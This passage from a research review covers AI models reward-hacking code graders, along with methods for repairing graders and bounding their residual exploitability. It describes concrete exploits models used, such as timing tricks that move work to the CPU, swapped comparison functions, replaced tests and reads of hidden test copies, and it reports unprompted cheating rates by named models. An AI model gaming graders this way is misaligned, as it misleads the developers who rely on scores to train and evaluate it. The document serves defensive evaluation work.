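Even the full loop sometimes stopped too early. On one KernelBench task, the grader withstood three attacks in a row after five repairs, and the loop recorded it as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit by moving the calculation to the CPU, since the grader's timer measured only the GPU.

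The overall improvement was still large. Across Terminal-Bench, SETA and KernelBench, Opus 5 could at first exploit 295 tasks without hints. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

### One repair from a bank of attacks

Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated grader, with a budget of 45 tries, and then repaired the grader once using the whole bank. One version of this method validated the repair with honest solutions and the other did not. The attacks are again by Opus 5:

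| Repair method | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Grader-aware attacks | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair from the bank, validated | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair from the bank, not validated | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated search and repair, validated | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated search performed best on every kind of attack. The unvalidated repair came close on grader-aware attacks, but in doing so it rejected many more honest solutions. The two validated methods differ by about 20 percentage points.

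The astronomy library bug-fixing task suggests why a bank falls short. In both methods, the repairs added tests that the submission couldn't replace. Those tests still relied on a comparison function from a standard mathematics library, and submitted code could swap that function for one that never reported an error. The bank method did not fix this. The repeated loop attacked its own repaired grader, found the swap and removed the dependency, then blocked several later tricks. Opus 5's grader-aware attacks succeeded in all three attempts against the bank method's grader and never against the loop's.

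An attacker has little reason to tamper with the comparison function while it can still replace the tests. An exploit library collected before test replacement is blocked will therefore tend to contain many examples of this easier exploit and few of the ones that matter after the fix.

But the comparison has several confounds. Repeated search cost an estimated $152.59 in model fees and the bank method $25.41, about a sixth as much. The number of attacks probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because 15 rounds of three attempts also come to 45. Repeated search also reached 76.8% after only two rounds, with at most six attempts per task. But it had more chances to write a repair that passed validation, and it spent more on checking repairs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal spending limits what they can attribute to adaptation. They also selected tasks that Luna could solve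 honestly and could exploit, so the rates may not carry over to other tasks.

The experiment's main limitation is that it compares a fixed set of attacks with a search that adapts to each repair, not recorded exploits with classes. Neither method wrote membership rules or generated variants from them, and the repairing model in the loop was told to cover the whole class behind each attack. The result is good evidence for attacking the current grader again after every repair, but it doesn't show whether a suite of generated variants would have done better than the bank of 15.

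### Harder tasks with the same exploits

An attack rate near zero can also mean that the tasks were too easy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on standard and hard versions of the same tasks. The hard versions had more data, decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same opportunities to cheat. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

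All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions than on the standard tasks. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rises from zero are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

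Only the task differed between the two versions, so a suite of exploits would have given identical results for both. Nobody told these models to cheat, and the most likely explanation is that a shortcut becomes more attractive as the honest solution gets longer. Difficulty should matter less for a model told to cheat, because it looks for an exploit on easy and hard tasks alike. Teams that want to know how often a model will cheat without being told to should include tasks near the limit of what it can do honestly.

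### Attacks on software that somebody had already patched

Computer security has a longer record of what happens after a narrow repair. Google tracks *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is available, and has counted how many were variants of already public bugs. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found 6 variants among 24 zero-days. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) found at least 9 among 18. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 of 41 (41%) for all of 2022. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years. The latest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), covers 90 zero-days from 2025 but doesn't count variants, so the 2022 share seems to be the most recent.

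Many of the original patches blocked only the path the known exploit took. For example, one patch for Apple's iOS checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. Google calls a patch complete only if it is both correct, meaning nobody can exploit the bug anymore, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every variant.

An exploit library would have caught some of these cases. Google lists two of the 17 as old patches that had stopped working, and replaying a recorded exploit detects this kind of failure. Most of the other 15 would have needed broader tests.

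Google suggests that the rise from 25% to 41% may have come from defenders getting better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them, so it doesn't prove that patches got worse. The counts also start from successful attacks, so they don't measure what share of patches left a variant open.

In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent repair 101 known software vulnerabilities while another attacked each repair. In 41% of runs, the patch blocked the original exploit, but the attacker then found a different exploit of the same vulnerability. A model wrote these patches rather than the software's maintainers, but the figure suggests that Google's cases aren't rare accidents.

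### The comparison that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to compare an exploit library with a class-level suite for graders when both are given the same resources. The closest earlier results, from Du and colleagues' work on fault families and Li, Wu and Liu's work on sampling by mechanism, both favour classes, but neither experiment equalised resources or tracked the suites through successive repairs.

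*P2Patch* has the best test design to borrow. Every exploit its attacking model found became a permanent requirement for the patch, but Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final patch on exploits that had played no part in the repair. Repeated repair blocked 84.7% of those exploits, compared with 78.1% for a single repair by Claude Code. On a harder set of exploits that the maintainers' official fix had failed to block, the figures were 62.5% and 42.1%. Like the October study, though, this compares repeated repair with a single attempt.

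A proper experiment would vary the two things separately:

| Material for the repair | One repair | Repeated search and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded exploits | Zeng and colleagues' bank of 15 | Zeng and colleagues' loop |
| Variants generated from classes | untested | untested |

It could run as follows:

1. Give every group the same graders, the same seed exploits and the same budget, including people's time. The library groups spend their budget on finding and recording more exploits. The class groups spend theirs on describing weaknesses, generating variants and checking them.
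2. Have the same model repair the graders for every group, with the same validation against honest solutions and, within each column of the table, the same number of attempts.
3. Test the repaired graders with two sets of exploits that no group has seen: new variants of the seed classes, and exploits from other classes.
4. Bring in a fresh attacker, preferably a newer model from a different developer, for unhinted and grader-aware attempts.
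5. After each round, record the suite's rejection rate beside the attacker's success rate, and note when the suite becomes saturated but misleading.

Somebody outside the class groups has to write the unseen variants. Otherwise the variants would probably have the same slots as the suite, and the test would miss what the suite misses, as with the template that varied only how far the path climbed. The organisers should also fix the class boundaries in advance, so that nobody can later exclude an embarrassing exploit.

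Groups using exploit libraries need to spend their whole budget. Storing a recorded exploit costs almost nothing, so comparing a cheap library with an expensive generator would mostly measure the value of spending more. A fair test compares a thousand generated variants with whatever exploits an attacking model could have found for the same money.

The experiment wouldn't have to be expensive. If a fresh attacker can exploit 30% of the tasks after one method and 20% after another, detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 290 tasks per group, or fewer if every group works on the same tasks. Terminal Wrench already includes recorded exploits for more than 320 tasks. Zeng and colleagues' full loop cost $1.45 per task in model fees, so four groups of 300 tasks would cost about $1,700, plus the final attacks and staff time.

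Class-level suites should do better on the new variants of the seed classes, because they are designed to catch such variants. The fresh attacker is the harder test. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of repaired grader, the repairs based on generated variants were blocking exploits that attackers don't use, and the money would be better spent on more attacks. If it succeeds less often against the graders repaired with class-level suites, and those suites also take more rounds to become misleading, class-level testing is worth its extra cost.

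## Deciding whether a class is closed

Whichever kind of suite developers use, they eventually have to decide whether a class is closed. They can conclude that it is from an argument that no exploit in the class can succeed. If the argument's assumptions are true, it covers even exploits that nobody has thought of. They can also reach that conclusion after a search finds no working exploit, but this is evidence only about the kind of search they ran.

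A failed replay is weak evidence that a class is closed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) separates two things a repair can achieve. *Route closure* means that the recorded exploit no longer works. *Empirical channel closure* means that, in a stated number of fresh attempts by a stated set of models, none reaches the protected information by any route. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had read a protected change in the project's version history. A repair removed that access, and the replay failed. But the container still held a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and one of seven fresh attempts read it.

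The team deleted the copy, and two models then made a few more attempts without reaching the hidden material. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the class is closed. If there had been another copy that was equally easy to find, eight attempts would all have missed it 29% of the time.

### Arguments that no member can succeed

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, runs the agent's code under an account that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs. It also ends the agent's processes before it computes the reward. The argument for closing the class "submitted code writes its own score" is short: the code needs permission to write the file, and the account doesn't have it. This covers every programming language and every trick, so generating more variants would add little. But the argument depends on several assumptions:

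- The operating system enforces the permissions.
- No service with more privileges will write the file for the agent.
- The grader ends every process that the agent started.
- The score depends on nothing else that the agent can change.
- The environment that actually runs has the settings that the developers reviewed.

Any of these assumptions can be false. In the sandbox that Zheng and colleagues studied, for example, a management service wrote to a protected folder when the agent asked it to. The last assumption is easy to overlook. Luo and colleagues describe a task with a configuration field that exposed the identifier of the correct solution. The benchmark's software never used that field, so deleting it would have looked like a repair but changed nothing. Developers can test most of these assumptions directly, which is usually much easier than looking for an exploit. For instance,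 they can try to write to the reward file from the agent's account.

Some checks don't support an argument of this kind. For PHP and Ruby projects, *Multi-step SWE* detects copies with renamed variables by comparing the structure of the agent's code with that of the original project's code. An agent could presumably avoid detection by restructuring the copy more thoroughly. The evidence for this check comes from a search, in which the developers attacked their own graders and added a check after each successful attack.

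### How much a failed search counts

A failed search is better evidence if the attacker is capable, can read the grader's code, is independent of the model that made the repairs, and makes many attempts. The table ranks some common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What could still get through |
|---|---|
| The recorded exploit fails on replay | any other member of the class |
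| The repairing model's own attacks fail a few times | exploits that this model doesn't think of |
| A stronger model from another developer fails without the grader's code | exploits that are hard to guess but easy to spot in the code |
| The same model fails with hints about known exploits as well | unpublished exploits |
| The same model fails with the code, feedback and hundreds of attempts | rare exploits, and those that only a later model could find |

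Access to the grader's code seems to matter most. In the October study by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 failed to exploit the repaired KernelBench tasks in all 159 unhinted attempts, three on each of 53 tasks. When it could read the grader's code, it succeeded at least once on 47 of the 53. On Terminal-Bench, all its unhinted attempts failed on 84 of 102 tasks, but the published totals imply that its attempts with the code succeeded on at least 55 of those 84. Changing the attacker made less difference. With the code, the three models tested exploited between 75.5% and 90.6% of the repaired KernelBench tasks. Attacker strength still matters, because a stronger model more than doubled the share of tasks found to be exploitable in Rajan's audit.

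An attacker built on the same model as the repairer will probably have the same blind spots. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem if the grader will be used to train that same model, because the model would tend to miss the same exploits during training. This is reasonable for a short training run, but training also changes the model and rewards it for any exploits it finds by chance. A grader that developers reuse for several generations of models needs an outside attacker.

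### The bound from zero successes

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true success rate were any higher, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For more than about 20 attempts, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The table applies the formula to results from the June and October studies:

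| Attempts without a success | Independent units | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro on a repaired KernelBench grader | 49 | 5.9% |
| Hinted attacks by the same model | 133 | 2.2% |
| The same hinted attacks, counted by strategy | 15 | 18% |
| Hinted attacks that used one particular strategy | 9 | 28% |
| Unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 5 on one task | 3 | 63% |

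The hinted attacks came from 15 published strategies. Zhong and colleagues had Gemini try each strategy nine times and excluded a few attempts that produced no code, which left 133. Attempts based on the same hint are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the experiment would contain only 15 independent results, and the bound would be about 18% instead of 2.2%. The true bound is probably between the two. Even 18% may be too low for strategies nobody has reported, because it assumes that the 15 are a random sample of possible strategies, when they are the ones people had found and published.

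The evidence for a single exploit class is even weaker. One of the 15 strategies replaces the functions that time the program. Only about nine of the 133 attempts used it, so the bound for that class is about 28%.

The last row applies to the 201 tasks in the October study that Opus 5 could exploit at first but not in three attempts after the repairs. For any one of those tasks, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The tasks should not be pooled into 603 failed attempts, which would give a bound of 0.5%, because they were selected for having no successful attempts after the repairs. If Opus 5 had a 20% chance per attempt on every task, it would still fail all three attempts on about half the tasks.

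The 201 tasks are good evidence that the repairs helped overall, but not that any particular task is closed. Zeng and colleagues describe their loop's "robust" label as "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee".

### Estimating the mechanisms that nobody has found

When attacks do succeed, their pattern gives some information about what testers have not yet found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to counting species in a rainforest. If many of the insect species a biologist has caught have turned up only once, the biologist has probably missed many others. A tester can apply the same reasoning to bugs, or to the mechanisms behind exploits.

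The main tool is the *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, it grew out of their wartime work on German naval ciphers. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

unseen probability ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can pick one of the *n* observations at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample, and the chance of picking such an observation is *f*₁/*n*.

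In an invented example, an attacker has made 200 successful attacks on a grader, and the developers have sorted them into 12 mechanisms. Four mechanisms appeared once, two appeared twice, and the other six account for the remaining 192 attacks. The estimated probability that the next successful attack will use a new mechanism is 4/200, or 2%.

The *Chao1 estimate* gives the total number of mechanisms. It also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice, and *S*, the number of kinds found so far:

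total ≈ *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 12 + (199/200) × 16/4 ≈ 16

Statisticians treat the estimate of 16 mechanisms as a lower bound, so the grader probably has at least four that nobody has found. Together, those four would account for only about 2% of successful attacks. A developer might stop searching after seeing only the 2% figure but continue after seeing the estimate of 16.

The estimates are rough. Böhme tested them on a fuzzer exploring an image library, counting each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths. The estimate was too high at first and then too low, although Böhme found that accuracy generally improved as the campaigns went on.

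The Good–Turing estimate is also conservative only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated samples of 25 reports of 20 equally common bugs. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. It is also zero whenever nothing has appeared exactly once. In the invented example, if each of the four rare mechanisms turned up once more, the estimate would drop from 2% to 0%, which would be far too low.

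The estimate also depends on what the developers count as a separate mechanism. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use the same mathematics to measure gaps in training data and point out that merging categories lowers the estimate. If the developers decided that the four rare mechanisms were all "tampering with a file", that category would have four attacks and the estimate would again be zero. If they counted every difference in wording, all 200 attacks would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Before counting, they need to set a rule for telling mechanisms apart, preferably one that groups exploits by the repair that stops them.

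### Attackers that learn and graders that change

Both estimates, like the zero-success bound, assume that the probabilities stay fixed. This is often false for fuzzers, and even more so for models in training. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied fuzzers that use earlier results to choose new inputs. The chance of finding a particular error increases as such a fuzzer learns, so the standard estimators substantially understate the risk. A tester who relied on them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. A model in reinforcement learning also builds on partial successes, so the estimators are likely to understate the risk there too.

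Exploits that depend on each other cause the opposite error. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which a single test run reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, rather than each such thing, which gives 0.03. Someone testing a grader should likewise count an attack that combines three new tricks as one attack.

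Repairs cause the most serious problem. In the invented example, the 2% describes the grader as it was during the 200 attacks. Once the developers block all 12 mechanisms, an attacker that kept choosing tricks in the old proportions would rarely succeed. But a real attacker would stop using the blocked tricks and try others.

For the same reason, only attempts made since the last repair count towards a zero-success bound. The October loop could make 45 attacks on a task over 15 rounds, but if it stopped after a round in which every attack failed, only three of those attacks had been tried against the final version of the grader.

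### Graders that looked closed

The June study by Zhong and colleagues contains a clear case of false closure. Their loop marked a grader as robust after three attacks in a row failed. When the attacker had no access to the grader and repairs were not shared, the loop marked the KernelBench grader as robust at round 2, although 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted attacks still succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks succeeded at the same rates as on the original grader, 44% with hints and 61% without.

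| Version of the loop | Declared robust | Gemini's hinted attacks that still succeed | Opus 4.7's unhinted attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the grader's code nor shared repairs | round 2 | 52% | 61% |
| Shared repairs only | round 5 | 6% | 6% |
| Grader's code only | round 8 | 2% | 0% |
| Both | never | 0% | 0% |

The loop with the strongest attacker produced the best grader but never labeled it robust, because the attacker kept finding new exploits until the researchers stopped the run. When a loop stops early and labels its grader robust, the grader may be secure or the attacker may be weak.

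Stopping at the first run of failures makes this worse. If an attacker has a 30% chance of success per attempt, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time. Even if the repairs achieved nothing, the loop would have an 88% chance of ending within five rounds with the grader judged robust. These figures assume the attempts are independent, though the attacker saw summaries of its earlier failures within a round. Developers should therefore fix the number of final attempts in advance and make all of them on the finished grader.

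The June loop could also end in success if the repairing model classified three successful attacks in a row as legitimate solutions. If the model misclassified an exploit this way, the search could end with the exploit still working.

A class can also reopen. In the full version of the loop, one of Gemini's 49 unhinted attacks (2%) succeeded against the round 2 grader, 61% succeeded against the round 5 grader, and none succeeded against the round 8 grader. The success rate for hinted attacks went from 17% to 41% to zero. The attacks were the same each time, so only the grader had changed.

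These figures are for the relaxed graders, which omit the two overly strict checks that had blocked honest work. Those checks had probably been blocking exploits that earlier repairs no longer caught, because the repairs had been lost or weakened. A team that tested the grader at round 2 and recorded the class as "nearly closed" would have been badly wrong three rounds later.

### Planting weaknesses to test the search

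Developers can measure a search's *recall*, the share of existing weaknesses that it finds, by planting some weaknesses for it to find. Roth and colleagues planted folders of solutions and tests, though they did so to measure how often models cheat.

Suppose someone outside the team plants ten weaknesses in a copy of a grader, and the search finds eight of them along with 12 real ones. Finding eight of ten suggests a recall of 80%, so the real total would be about 12/0.8 = 15, with roughly three still missing. But ten plants is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 44% to 97%, so the real total could be from 12 to 27. Even if the search had found all ten, the formula for zero failures would only show that its recall was at least 74%.

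This calculation also assumes that the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones, but the evidence suggests they may be easier. When the prompt warned against unintended solutions, half of the first accesses that Roth and colleagues logged came in the first quarter of the run. In Zheng and colleagues' collection of mostly natural exploits, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. The settings differ, but a labelled folder is easier to notice than a flaw in a timing function.

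Recall on one kind of weakness may not carry over to another, either. Roth and colleagues compared four models on several benchmarks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions. Developers should therefore plant weaknesses from the class they want to close, vary how hard they are to find, and remove them before anyone uses the grader.

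### How much closure is worth paying for

The bound falls below 10% after 29 failed attempts, below 1% after 299, and below 0.1% after nearly 3,000. Roth and colleagues paid about $2,500 for 2,225 agent runs, or $1.12 each. At that price, a 1% bound would cost about $335 for one task and $30,000 for an 89-task benchmark. If the weakness is in code that the tasks share, attempts on different tasks test the same code, so developers can get a useful bound for much less.

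An exploit that succeeds 1% of the time may be tolerable in a benchmark, but it is more of a concern in training. If the algorithm compares attempts in groups of eight and the model tries the exploit in every attempt, about 8% of the groups will contain a rewarded exploit.

But not every leak does much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems from the public MBPP set. Five training runs used the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. Five others used about 105 different tests per problem. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance and decided that a gap of less than 1.5 percentage points on new problems would count as no meaningful harm.

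After 400 training steps, the models trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Two other small models also stayed within the limit. The original tests were still flawed. They inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, while the rest failed the extra tests for other reasons. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the model had made the same mistakes before training began. The original tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it to look for more.

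The result applies to small models, short problems and a fairly short training run. Zhang also cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which consistent grading errors in arithmetic training led to anything from stalled progress to collapse. Anthropic's model that trained on 80 exploitable environments learned to attack the systems around it. A plausible explanation for the different results is that the harm depends on whether a model can learn to aim at the weakness. A missing edge case in one problem's tests rewards a mistake that the model might make anyway, while a score file that the agent can write to allows any output to be rewarded on every task. Developers with a limited budget should first close weaknesses that a model can learn to aim at.

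For the first kind, a cheap check can show where to spend money. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Problems with more flagged solutions tended to give more undeserved reward later (rank correlation 0.80). For a benchmark, though, an 8-point inflation is a serious error, whether or not it would harm a model in training.

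### The closure record

A team that decides to stop should write down what it is claiming, so that others can tell when the claim no longer holds. The record below is for the class of exploits that tamper with KernelBench's timing functions, based on the June study's final grader:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Class rule | A submission belongs if it earns the reward because its code changed a function that the grader uses to time it. |
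| Version | The final grader for the first KernelBench task, after removal of the two overly strict checks |
| Argument and assumptions | The grader saves the original built-in functions before it loads the submission. This assumes that the submission can't reach the saved copies and that they include everything the timing depends on. |
| Search evidence | About nine attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a description of the exploit but without the grader's code or any feedback. None reached the 12-fold speed-up that counted as a success. |
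| Bound | 28% per attempt for this attacker |
| Honest work accepted | 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Decision | Provisionally closed to attackers who can't see the code. Not tested against those who can. |
| Events that reopen it | Any change to the grader or its shared code, a new version of the underlying software, a stronger model, a false assumption, or a new exploit that fits the rule |

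The entry for honest work matters because a grader that nobody can pass stops every exploit but is useless. Luo and colleagues blocked network access in a robot-modelling task after three models had downloaded the answer from different places. Only one of nine new attempts then passed. If none had, they would have reported the task as sealed but not yet ready for reuse.

A stronger model is a reopening event because it may use weaknesses that earlier models left alone. Among the SWE-bench Pro tasks that both Claude Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.7 passed, Luo and colleagues found 25 on which only Fable 5 had cheated and one on which only Opus 4.7 had. The cheating rate fell sharply with newer models, to 11% of tasks for Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. But the weaknesses may still have been open. The newer models may have stopped using them, or the results may reflect differences in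 access to the version history and the network, which the researchers didn't hold constant. The search evidence in a closure record should therefore come from models that were told to cheat.

When one of these events happens, the team can start with quick checks, such as replaying the exploit library and retesting each assumption. If those pass, it still has to make a new set of attempts, because failures against the old grader don't count towards a bound for the new one.
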